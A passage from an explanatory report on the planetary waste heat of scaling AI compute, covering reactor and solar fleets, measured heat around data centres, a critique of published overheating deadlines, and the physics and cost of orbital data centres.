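The table omits wind because the world's winds couldn't supply this much power. The solar figures cover only the extra sunlight absorbed, not the shifts in rainfall that so many panels would cause. A solar fleet this large would have to cover both bright and dark ground, so its warming would probably fall between the values in the two solar rows.

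### What 1,000 TW from reactors would do

A fleet running on today's kind of reactor would release 3,000 TW of heat, about 150 times current human energy use. This would produce a forcing of 5.9 W/m², more than twice the 2.7 W/m² from greenhouse gases. With the IPCC's likely range for feedbacks, the planet would eventually warm by 3.7 to 6 °C. That is nearly as large as the difference between the last ice age and preindustrial times, about 5 to 7 °C, but this warming would start from a warm climate.

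This would add to the roughly 1.4 °C of warming that people have already caused, for a total of about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite simulations in which rapid warming of about that size causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that could survive the heat die out when others they depend on disappear. Such simulations are far less certain than measurements. But the harm to the biosphere would be severe even without such a collapse, and clean electricity would not prevent it, because the heat comes from the power itself.

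Balbi and Lingam also discuss warming of 12 °C, which could make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 °C of warming, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans. By their equation, that much warming would take 172 W/m², or 88,000 TW of heat. Feedbacks would considerably lower the heat required, but 3,000 TW would still be far too little.

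Their own power ceiling appears to contradict this. They put the maximum for an Earth-like planet at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the logarithm of the power they use. That is only about 300 to 1,000 TW. Their formula multiplies the Earth's surface area by the range of sunlight over which a planet can keep liquid water, which is about 900 W/m² for a star like the sun. The result should be around 460,000 TW, or 1.17 on the scale. The published values match the formula's result if that range is entered as a multiple of the Earth's sunlight instead of in W/m², so they probably come from a mix-up of units. The corrected figure isn't a safe limit for the Earth either, because it describes a planet that starts out at the cold edge of the habitable range.

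Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, proposed a much stricter limit of 1,000 TW of heat. He cited speculation among climatologists that about 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. With feedbacks, these amounts would warm the planet by about 1.6 and 3.1 °C. Ice sheets take centuries to thousands of years to melt, so the 2,000 TW would have to continue for that long. His limit is still a good rough guide to where waste heat becomes a serious planetary problem. The reactor-powered fleet would release three times as much heat as the 1,000 TW limit allows.

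Giant sunshades in orbit could cool the planet while the fleet kept running. Offsetting 5.9 W/m² would take a reduction of only about 2.5 percent in the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which would hardly affect most plants. Freitas rejected sunshades because he thought they would devastate photosynthesis, but that objection is much stronger for a fleet ten times larger. At 1,000 TW, the more serious problems are changes in rainfall and the danger of a sudden temperature rise if the shade failed.

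### Carbon against heat in the 1 TW case

Waste heat from the smaller fleet would be a minor problem. If the fleet ran on nuclear power, the heat would add 0.006 W/m² and warm the planet by 0.005 °C. Gas plants with 50 percent efficiency would release 2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which would add 0.004 W/m² and warm the planet by about 0.003 °C. The carbon dioxide from burning that gas would soon cause far more warming than the heat.

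Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, compared the heat from burning fuel with the heat trapped by the resulting carbon dioxide. For a new power plant that runs continuously, the trapped heat overtakes the direct heat in less than half a year. Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months* gives the times as 95 days for coal, 124 for oil and 161 for gas.

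The plant's efficiency doesn't affect these times, because a plant that burns less fuel emits proportionally less of both heat and carbon dioxide. Coal has the shortest time because it releases the most carbon dioxide per joule of heat.

The same comparison for the 1 TW fleet starts from its 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At today's concentration, each billion tonnes in the air adds about 0.0016 W/m², and oceans and plants gradually absorb part of it:

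| Time running on gas | Forcing from direct heat | Forcing from the fleet's carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide compared with heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.004 W/m² | 0.006 W/m² | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 0.004 W/m² | 0.05 W/m² | 12 times |
| 30 years | 0.004 W/m² | 0.12 W/m² | 30 times |

In this estimate, the warming effect of the carbon dioxide exceeds that of the waste heat after about eight months, later than the 161 days that Zhang and Caldeira found. One likely reason is that an added tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat when the air already contains more of it.

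Over its whole time in the air, the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps more than 100,000 times as much energy as the burning released, according to Zhang and Caldeira.

Replacing the gas with reactors would therefore raise the fleet's waste heat by half but cut its total forcing after 30 years by a factor of about 20. Waste heat is a poor argument against nuclear power at this scale, and would be a reason to prefer solar power only for a fleet hundreds of times larger.

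### Heat in cities and regions

Waste heat is well above the global average in the places where people use the most energy. In 2005, human energy use added 0.028 W/m² of heat worldwide, but 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, according to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from a US atmospheric research organisation. City centres commonly release tens of watts per square metre. Daytime estimates for parts of central Tokyo exceed 400 W/m², which is more than the ground absorbs from the sun, averaged over day and night.

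In the climate simulations of *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, this local heat warmed whole continents in only one scenario for 2100, by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The simulations showed no significant continental warming from present energy use or from the amount projected for 2040, but they did show significant local warming wherever present human heat exceeded 3 W/m², according to the abstract that Skeptical Science reproduces.

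In *Anthropogenic Heat Release*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2014) used satellite data to map the heat released by human activity from 1992 to 2009 and found it concentrated in economically developed areas. When they put that heat into a climate model, high-latitude parts of Eurasia and North America warmed by 1 to 2 °C, according to a summary by the Meteorological Society of Japan (2014). This warming is surprisingly large for so little heat, and it depends on the model shifting winds far from the cities. Winter weather at high latitudes varies a lot from year to year, so the result needs confirmation from other models before anyone relies on it.

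### Measurements around data centres

In May 2026, researchers at Arizona State University published the first direct measurements of air temperature upwind and downwind of data centres. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four sites in the Phoenix area, with capacities of 36 to 169 megawatts. Using several cars let them measure both sides at the same time (*Turning down the heat from data centers*, Arizona State University, 2026).

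The air downwind of the sites was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most 2.2 °C warmer, and the researchers could detect the difference up to 500 metres away. The figures come from only five drives, according to Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026). Some press reports made the effect sound larger. For example, Construction Dive wrote that the sites had warmed neighbourhoods a third of a mile away by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), which combines the highest reading with the greatest distance at which the researchers could detect any warming.

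A rough calculation shows that warming of this size is plausible. If a data centre releases 169 megawatts into a light breeze of 2 metres per second, and the heat mixes through a stream of air 500 metres wide and 100 metres deep, the air warms by about 1.5 °C. The effect fades as the stream spreads and mixes with the air above, but a degree matters in Phoenix, where summer heat kills people. The extra warmth also makes residents run their air conditioners more, which releases more heat into the street.

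Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues made a much bigger claim in a March 2026 preprint, *The data heat island effect*. They used satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, covering thousands of data centres outside dense cities. For each one, they compared the temperature when it started operating with the average for the previous five years. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C across the sites. They reported warming of 1 °C up to 4.5 kilometres away and a detectable effect out to 10 kilometres, and counted 343 million people living within that distance.

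Critics soon pointed out that surface temperature differs from air temperature. On a sunny day, a car park can be far hotter than the air above it. Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects, argued that the satellites had mostly measured new roofs and tarmac. Each pixel in the data covers a square half a kilometre wide. If a tenth of it changes from grass to surfaces 20 °C hotter, the pixel's average rises by 2 °C, even though the remaining grass is no warmer. Marinoni and colleagues didn't compare data centres with warehouses or other new buildings, so they couldn't separate the effect of waste heat from that of the new surfaces.

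Masley also checked whether the servers could produce enough heat to warm the ground by 1.5 °C, as the preprint reports. A large data centre drawing 100 megawatts would supply 12.5 W/m² if all its heat went into the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer takes at least 15 W/m², because a warmer surface loses heat faster. Most of the heat actually rises and blows away. If 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, the warming is only 0.02 to 0.05 °C. Judge (2026), writing for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of the preprint's sites are smaller, at around 10 to 20 megawatts, and that many predate the AI boom.

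The preprint shows the temperature jumping just as the data centres start operating, which remains hard to explain. Construction should have warmed the surface earlier, and servers should warm it gradually, since operators take months or years to fill a building. Masley suggested that the recorded opening dates might be unreliable, but said he couldn't account for the jump.

A study of Japan's largest cluster of data centres, near Tokyo, tested these explanations in more detail. It used 13 years of satellite images to compare 12 data centres with control sites, according to *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026). At night, when server heat should be easiest to detect, the surface temperature over the buildings hardly rose, and the wider cluster warmed by less than 0.3 °C. The large regional warming reported in the preprint would have required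 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites can release.

The Tokyo results also count against part of the critics' explanation. Roofs and car parks don't always make a site hotter, at least not in Japan, where new data centres cooled the surface by 1.8 to 2.2 °C during the day because their roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. The researchers did find night-time warming in drier and continental climates, but it began during construction, before any servers were running.

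The lead author, Jiawei Jing, works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the outcome, but the energy calculation doesn't depend on that, and Masley had independently reached a similar conclusion. The Tokyo study also reports that air can warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated cooling vents in dry climates, which is close to the average measured in Phoenix. The evidence so far supports warming of about a degree in the air close to a large site, but not a heat island 10 kilometres across.

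A gigawatt campus that covers 4 square kilometres and runs at half load gives off about 125 W/m² of heat over its whole site. If it makes its own electricity with gas turbines that are 40 percent efficient, the total rises to about 310 W/m², more than the same land absorbs from the sun on average. Under Masley's assumption that 2 to 5 percent of the heat reaches the ground within 1.6 kilometres, the surface would then warm by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 °C, about ten times his estimate for a 100-megawatt site.

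## Step 7: Checking published claims about overheating

Published dates for when AI, or energy use in general, will overheat the Earth range from 6.5 years to about a thousand. Most of that spread comes from inputs that a reader can check in a few minutes with five questions:

1. What does the calculation start from? People use about 370 times as much energy as data centres do. At 15 percent growth a year, that difference is worth about 40 years.
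2. What growth rate does it use, and what was growing at that rate? A small new industry can grow much faster than a whole economy.
3. Where does the energy come from? Fuels and reactors add new heat to the planet, solar panels add less, and wind turbines add almost none.
4. How strongly does the climate respond? The simple heat-balance equation gives about 0.3 °C per W/m², and feedbacks raise that to about 0.8 °C.
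5. What counts as harm? Boiling the planet's surface takes roughly a hundred times as much heat as wrecking its ecosystems.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth could reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, expect heat to cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a growing civilisation has about 1,000 years before its planet becomes uninhabitable. Forethought estimates that chip production on Earth could grow 300,000-fold. It doesn't present this as a warning, but growth on that scale implies an enormous use of sunlight.

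| Claim | Starting point | Growth | Energy source | Climate response | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachtrieb and Smith: 67 years | All human energy use, 20 TW | 15% a year | Sources that add new heat | Simple balance, no feedbacks | 100 °C |
| Zhu and Zhu: 6.5 years | The planet's present heat gain | None | Not separated | Fixed amount of heat per degree | 1.5 °C of warming |
| Balbi and Lingam: about 1,000 years | Energy use in 1800, 0.7 TW | 1 to 3% a year | New heat or solar | Simple balance, no feedbacks | 6 °C and 42 °C of warming |
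| Forethought: 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity, and world energy use | None, since it is a ceiling | Solar power on Earth | Left out | None |

### Boiling in 67 years

Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in moving industry into space. They ask when waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin (100 °C). The heat this takes is

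extra heat = absorbed sunlight × [(373 ÷ T₀)⁴ − 1]

They define T₀ as the temperature at which the Earth radiates as much energy as it absorbs from the sun, which is 255 kelvin. With about 121,000 TW of absorbed sunlight, the extra heat is 434,000 TW. They start from all the energy people use, which is 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. The heat therefore has to grow by a factor of about 21,700. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 10, and dividing 10 by a growth rate of 0.15 per year gives 67 years.

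The formula therefore applies 15 percent annual growth to all energy use, including the fuel for cars, furnaces and steelworks. Nachtrieb and Smith took that rate from the growth in data centres over the past five years. By their own figures, world energy use grew by only 2.1 percent a year between 1964 and 2024. They don't expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined until about 2050, so total demand couldn't grow by 15 percent a year before then.

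Their computer simulation treats AI and other uses separately, with AI growing by 15 percent and other uses by 2 percent. It reaches the limits later than the formula does. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100 instead of 2085, and the oceans run out of deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, in 2200 instead of about 2170. The simulation tracks fuel and panels but not temperature, so demand keeps growing for decades after the planet would have boiled.

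*The Kelvin Limit*, a blog post that repeats the 67 years, takes the starting demand to be that of data centres alone. If that were so, the answer would be about a century:

| Starting power and growth | Event | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TW, 15% (as published) | 100 °C, T₀ = 255 K | 67 |
| 20 TW, 15% | 100 °C, T₀ = 288 K | 62 |
| 20 TW, 2.1% | 100 °C, T₀ = 255 K | 470 |
| Data centres' 0.055 TW, 15% | 100 °C, T₀ = 255 K | 106 |
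| Data centres' 0.055 TW, 15%, on nuclear power | 6 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 67 |

Using 255 kelvin as the Earth's surface temperature is a smaller mistake. The Earth would average 255 kelvin without a greenhouse effect, but its actual surface averages 288 kelvin. Using 288 halves the heat needed, but energy use doubles in less than five years at this growth rate, so the date moves only about five years earlier.

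The energy source matters more. The 434,000 TW needed is two and a half times all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so solar power couldn't supply it. At that rate, all the coal in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would last about two weeks. Of the sources they list, only fusion is large enough, and nobody has built a commercial fusion plant.

Choosing 100 °C as the limit errs in the opposite direction because, as *The Kelvin Limit* points out, life would suffer long before then. If 6 °C of warming is enough to collapse ecosystems, about 3,800 TW of heat would cause that collapse once feedbacks are included. Nuclear-powered data centres would release that much heat while drawing about 1,300 TW of electricity. Growing by 15 percent a year, they would reach that level in 67 years, which happens to match the published figure for reaching 100 °C. The published figure is therefore roughly right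 for 6 °C of warming instead, provided that data centres could grow 23,000-fold without slowing down. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices might slow them first.

### A breach within 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu base their much shorter deadline on the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared radiation it emits to space. The planet now absorbs more than it emits, mainly because people have added greenhouse gases to the air. About 90 percent of the surplus warms the oceans, according to *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), and the rest warms the land and air and melts ice.

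The calculation has three steps:

1. The Earth can warm by another 0.3 °C before it reaches 1.5 °C above preindustrial temperatures. Zhu and Zhu assume that each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 1.42 × 10²³ joules remain.
2. An imbalance of 1.36 W/m² over the whole surface adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 6.5 years.

The paper calls Earth's yearly energy imbalance of 2.19 × 10²² joules "un-emitted waste heat". Its main equation sets the imbalance equal to human waste heat, plus AI's waste heat, minus the waste heat AI helps people avoid, with no term for greenhouse gases. But all human energy use releases about 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, or 3 percent of the imbalance. The paper counts heat trapped by greenhouse gases as waste heat, even though its text says that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's heat is currently minor.

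The direct heat from data centres' electricity accounts for about 0.008 percent of the imbalance. If operators switched off every data centre today and nothing else changed, removing that heat would postpone the deadline by four and a half hours.

The equation also distorts the scenarios built on it. In the worst scenario, AI's heat shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. That would take an average of 200 to 430 TW of extra heat over the whole period, starting now, which is at least ten times all human energy use. In the best scenario, AI makes the economy so efficient that the imbalance turns negative. But ending all human energy use would remove only that 3 percent, so nearly all the cooling would have to come from lower greenhouse-gas levels. Zhu and Zhu ask AI developers to work on the greenhouse effect, but the equation can't represent the result.

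The date is more plausible than the reasoning behind it. People have already caused roughly 1.4 °C of warming, and recent warming has run at about 0.27 °C per decade, so the long-term average could pass 1.5 °C in about four years. Zhu and Zhu assume that more warming remains before that threshold, but also that warming is faster, equivalent to 0.46 °C per decade, and the two differences partly cancel. Their answer is also sensitive to the energy imbalance. Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* uses 0.6 W/m², which would lengthen their 6.5 years to about 15.

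Zhu and Zhu predict a "catastrophic, irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem" at 1.5 °C of warming. There is no good evidence that the whole biosphere collapses at that level, although coral reefs and ice sheets face growing danger around it. The 1.5 °C limit is a goal that governments set in the Paris Agreement of 2015. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, published a month after Zhu and Zhu's paper, repeats the 6.5-year figure and also describes the planet's heat gain as waste heat.

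Zhu and Zhu also propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues listed nine natural processes that keep the Earth in the state in which civilisation developed, and suggested how far people could safely disturb each one. The processes include climate, the ozone layer, fresh water, land use, biodiversity, and the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus. A boundary marks where risk starts to rise, with a margin for uncertainty, so crossing one doesn't mean immediate collapse.

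A tenth boundary for AI would fit badly with the existing nine, which concern natural processes that many industries disturb. There is no separate boundary for cars or cement. The climate boundary already includes a limit of 1 W/m² on the forcing that people cause. Waste heat is measured in the same units and could count toward that limit. Data centres' 0.0001 W/m² would use up a ten-thousandth of it. The proposed measure also subtracts the savings that AI brings elsewhere, and those savings would be very hard to determine.

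Their earlier paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), handles the energy source better. It separates fuels and reactors from solar and wind power, which it calls thermodynamically safe. That is nearly true of wind, but the paper leaves out the extra sunlight that dark solar panels absorb.

### Habitability lost in about 1,000 years

Balbi and Lingam's estimate applies to any civilisation on an Earth-like planet whose energy use keeps growing, with or without AI. They start from around 1800, when people used about 6,000 TWh a year (0.7 TW), and assume that nearly all energy becomes new heat. In their climate equation, 6 °C of warming takes about 10,000 TW, which is nearly 14 doublings from the 1800 level. At 1 percent annual growth, each doubling takes about 70 years, so energy use would reach that threshold about 970 years after 1800.

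The result barely depends on most of the inputs, because a tenfold error in the starting power or in the heat needed adds or removes only 3.3 doublings, or 230 years. Doubling the growth rate, by contrast, halves the time:

| Change to the inputs | Years from 1800 to the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 970 |
| Ten times as much energy use in 1800 | 740 |
| A tenth as much heat per unit of energy | 1,200 |
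| All energy from ideal solar panels (0.3 W of heat per watt) | 1,090 |
| Feedbacks included | 870 |
| 42 °C of warming instead of 6 °C | 1,180 |
| 2 percent growth | 490 |
| 3 percent growth | 330 |

Balbi and Lingam also calculate an upper limit on how long a civilisation could last if its planet began at the cold edge of the zone where water stays liquid. They find a limit of less than 1,000 years whenever growth is at least 1 percent. This result seems to contain the same mix-up of units as their power ceiling. If the range of sunlight is expressed in W/m², a planet like the Earth would have about 1,350 years at 1 percent growth, compared with about 620 using the mistaken units. An error of more than a thousandfold in one input changes the answer by only about a factor of two.

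Discover Magazine's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* notes that humanity is already 200 years into the process. Subtracting those 200 years from 970 overstates the time left, because energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800, not 1 percent. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year from today's 20 TW, it would cause 6 °C of warming in about 630 years, or 530 with feedbacks.

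The physics in this estimate is more reliable than in the other two warnings, but the deadline depends on energy use growing for centuries. At 1 percent a year, energy use would multiply by about 15,000 over 970 years. Balbi and Lingam treat this growth as an assumption to explore and say that other growth patterns deserve study. If growth stopped before energy use reached the threshold, there would be no deadline.

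### Room for 300,000 times more chip production

Forethought gets its ceiling of 300,000 by multiplying two factors. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity at the time, and Forethought believed this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's "energy capture" by around 3,000 times.

If the 3,000-fold increase starts from all the energy people now use, it comes to 60,000 TW, nearly half of the 122,000 TW of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Clouds and air stop much of the light, so only about 94,000 TW reaches the surface. To turn 60,000 TW of that into electricity, solar panels would have to cover all land and sea with an average efficiency of 64 percent.

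No existing panel comes close to that efficiency. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), which worked through the same question, lists the best laboratory cells at 39 percent under ordinary sunlight and concludes that covering the Earth with the best cells would supply about a thousand times present energy use. Forethought's factor of 3,000 therefore looks about two to three times too high. This is hard to see because its researchers round the 300,000-fold total to about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, which would need only a thousandfold increase in energy.

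If Forethought's factor of 3,000 refers to electricity alone, the total is about 10,000 TW, or 8 percent of absorbed sunlight. Generating that much with today's solar panels, densely packed, would still take about 250 million square kilometres, 1.7 times Earth's land area.

The share of sunlight that living things use can be a misleading measure of how much of the Earth's surface they need. According to Clamons, wild plants, plankton, crops and solar panels together use only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface, so half of the sunlight would be far more than the biosphere uses. But plants can't use light that falls somewhere else, and they need water, soil and nutrients in the same place. For example, crops, managed forests and pastures absorb about 22 TW of sunlight, a tiny share of the total, yet agriculture occupies 45 percent of the world's arable land.

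Reflective Disequilibrium gives a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 87 percent for solar cells with unlimited layers, each tuned to a different colour of light. Even at that efficiency, producing 60,000 TW would take nearly three-quarters of the sunlight that reaches the ground and the sea. The rest would be enough for scattered reserves, but most forests, grasslands and ocean plankton would lose their light. Rainfall would change too, because evaporating the water that falls as rain takes about 40,000 TW of the same sunlight, and water under panels evaporates more slowly.

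AI might cause only a small part of this damage. If the 300,000-fold increase applies to the 3 to 10 GW that AI chips then used, they would use roughly 1,000 to 3,000 TW. The 1,000 TW case is at the lower end of this range. In that case, other parts of the economy would use nearly all of the 60,000 TW.

Forethought deliberately set aside human constraints and asked only what physics allows. A limit that protected most of nature would be far lower. Densely packed solar panels on a tenth of the world's land, with none on the oceans, would supply about 600 TW. That is 30 times present energy use, but only a hundredth of what the 3,000-fold increase would supply.

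Such a limit would matter greatly to the biosphere but much less to Forethought's argument about how far AI could advance. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the gains from better software and better chips at about 19 orders of magnitude. Producing more chips on Earth adds another 5, so cutting the energy supply a hundredfold would lower the total from 24 to 22 orders of magnitude.

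## Step 8: Whether computing could move into space

Computers in orbit would avoid two of the limits in the earlier steps. Most of their waste heat radiates into space instead of warming the Earth, and their solar panels can collect sunlight that would have missed the planet, so plants lose none of it. A panel in the right orbit also receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of Google's Project Suncatcher. The best orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, where satellites almost never enter the Earth's shadow. They don't shade the Earth either, because they circle its edge as seen from the Sun.

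### The plans and their size

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved the network, called Starmind, with conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX will lose the licence unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and a million by 2040. The company expects to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

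Several rivals also have plans. The table combines filings listed in Marcy (2026), *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, with recent launches reported in Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

| Project | Planned size | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Up to 1 million satellites | Conditional licence, no launches yet |
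| Starcloud (US start-up) | Up to 88,000 satellites | FCC application filed, second spacecraft due in 2027 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | FCC application filed |
| Adaspace (China) | 2,800 satellites | First 12 in orbit since May 2025 |
| Google, Project Suncatcher | Clusters of, for example, 81 satellites | Test craft with four AI chips and 1 kilowatt of solar power, launched in October 2026 |

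SpaceX's first design, AI1, would draw 175 kilowatts on average, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?*. Tom's Hardware, however, gives its computing payload as 120 kilowatts. A million of them would draw 120 to 175 GW, which is two to three times what all data centres used in 2025 but less than a fifth of the 1 TW case. The 1,000 TW case would need at least 6 billion of them.

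### Getting rid of the heat

On Earth, air and water carry heat away from a data centre. In space, heat can leave only as infrared radiation. By the formula in Step 6, a perfect emitter at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel has two sides, and a good coating achieves about 90 percent of the ideal, so each square metre of panel sheds roughly 800 watts. Cooling 1 GW therefore takes about 1.25 square kilometres, and more once we count the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth:

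area = heat to remove ÷ (heat emitted per m² − heat absorbed per m²)

If a radiator absorbs 20 percent as much heat as it emits, it has to be 25 percent larger than one that absorbs none. At 40 percent, it has to be 67 percent larger. The formula comes from *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Raising the radiator's temperature from 350 to 385 kelvin cuts the area it needs by nearly a third. But 350 kelvin is already 77 °C, and the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them.

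In Turyshev's main example, 1 GW of computers needs about 2.5 square kilometres of radiators and 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels. The astrophysicist Adam Becker has called SpaceX's plan a fantasy, partly because a vacuum holds heat in like a thermos. Physics does limit how fast a satellite can cool, but one that can carry enough panels to power its chips can probably carry enough radiators to cool them.

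AI1's published figures are consistent with that. The Free Press Journal reports 160 square metres of radiators, while New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports 110. At the average load of 175 kilowatts, and ignoring absorbed heat, two-sided panels would run at about 50 °C with the larger area and 80 °C with the smaller. Some new AI servers accept coolant at 45 °C, so the larger area looks workable and the smaller one looks marginal.

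### How much mass has to go up

Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, including panels, radiators, structure and fuel. The world put just over 4,000 payloads into orbit in 2025, according to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026). If they averaged 575 kilograms, the mass of a recent Starlink internet satellite, their total mass was about 2,300 tonnes.

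| | 1 GW | 1 TW case |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to launch | 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes | 34 to 59 million tonnes |
| Starship flights at 200 tonnes each | 170 to 295 | 170,000 to 295,000 |
| Years of launches at the 2025 rate | 15 to 26 | 15,000 to 26,000 |

Satellites also wear out. If they last five years, operators of the 1 TW fleet would have to launch 7 to 12 million tonnes a year just to replace them, which means 90 to 160 Starship flights a day.

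SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that rockets like Starship could carry "millions of tons of mass per year to orbit". If the satellites last five years, each million tonnes launched per year can sustain a fleet of 85 to 150 GW, so several million would support a few hundred gigawatts. But Cuthbertson reports in *Starmind* that after eight years of development, Starship had reached orbit only twice by the time of the FCC's decision.

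Lighter satellites would help. Most designs keep the solar panels, computers and radiators separate, but *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite that combines all three in the same panels. Even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites for the 1 TW case would weigh 10 million tonnes. At Turyshev's figures, those for the 1,000 TW case would weigh 34 to 59 billion tonnes, about 20 to 30 times the world's yearly steel output. Nobody could plausibly launch that much mass from the ground, so the builders would need mines and factories on the Moon or the asteroids.

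### Radiation, repair, links and cost

Fast particles from space damage chips and flip bits in them, so Google tested its Trillium AI chip in a proton beam. Behind shielding, the chip would absorb a radiation dose of about 750 rad over five years in orbit. Its memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, and nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad.

Undetected errors are a bigger problem. They appeared about once per 17 rad, or nine times a year for each chip in orbit. That rate hardly matters when a chip is answering users' questions, but a training run on 100,000 chips would have an undetected error about every 36 seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

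Technicians can't easily replace a failed chip in orbit, so the simplest answer is to launch spares and spread the work over many satellites. In a 1 GW fleet of 10,000 satellites, losing one removes only 0.01 percent of the capacity. Short lifetimes are also less of a drawback because operators on the ground often replace AI servers after four to six years anyway.

Training needs very fast links between chips. Google's design requires about 10 trillion bits per second between neighbouring satellites, at least a hundred times the rate of commercial laser links. The satellites would fly only 100 to 200 metres apart, because a laser beam spreads out less over a short distance. A laboratory test reached 0.8 trillion bits per second in each direction.

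Links to the ground are slower, and clouds interrupt them. How much this matters depends on the work. Turyshev calculates that a 1-megawatt satellite running at half load could exchange 9 gigabytes with the ground per kilowatt-hour of computing if its link averaged 10 billion bits per second. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, GPT-5 would produce 6 to 36 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, or at most about 150 megabytes of text. Chatbot answers would therefore fit easily, but work that constantly moves large files to and from the ground might not.

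Cost is the strongest objection at present. Turyshev puts the infrastructure for a data centre on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would match that only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that total on a dedicated Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have dropped by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Reaching $200 on that trend would require launching another 370,000 tonnes, or about 180 Starship flights a year for a decade. At that price, launching a satellite with the same mass per kilowatt as a Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year it operates. US data centres pay $570 to $3,000 per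 kilowatt each year for electricity. Using Turyshev's higher figures for satellite mass, the launch cost would be $1,360 to $2,360, which is also within that range.

However, the comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, Turyshev's limit leaves only $50 to $800 per kilogram for building them. He thinks orbital computing would first become credible for processing data that satellites collect, such as images of the Earth. Computing for users on the ground would need cheap launches, long lifetimes, constant use and little data traffic all at once.

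### What still harms the Earth

If computers moved into orbit, the mines and chip plants needed to make them would still be on Earth. They would cause as much damage as before, and probably more, because recyclers can't recover metal from a satellite that burns up in the atmosphere.

A million satellites could raise emissions from launches and re-entries to roughly 70 to 150 times their current level, according to University College London researchers cited in Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind*. The FCC replied that launch emissions are outside its remit and that concerns about burning satellites "remain speculative". The size of the effects is uncertain, but the possible mechanisms are known. Rocket soot absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, and burning satellites leave aluminium oxide particles that could speed up ozone destruction.

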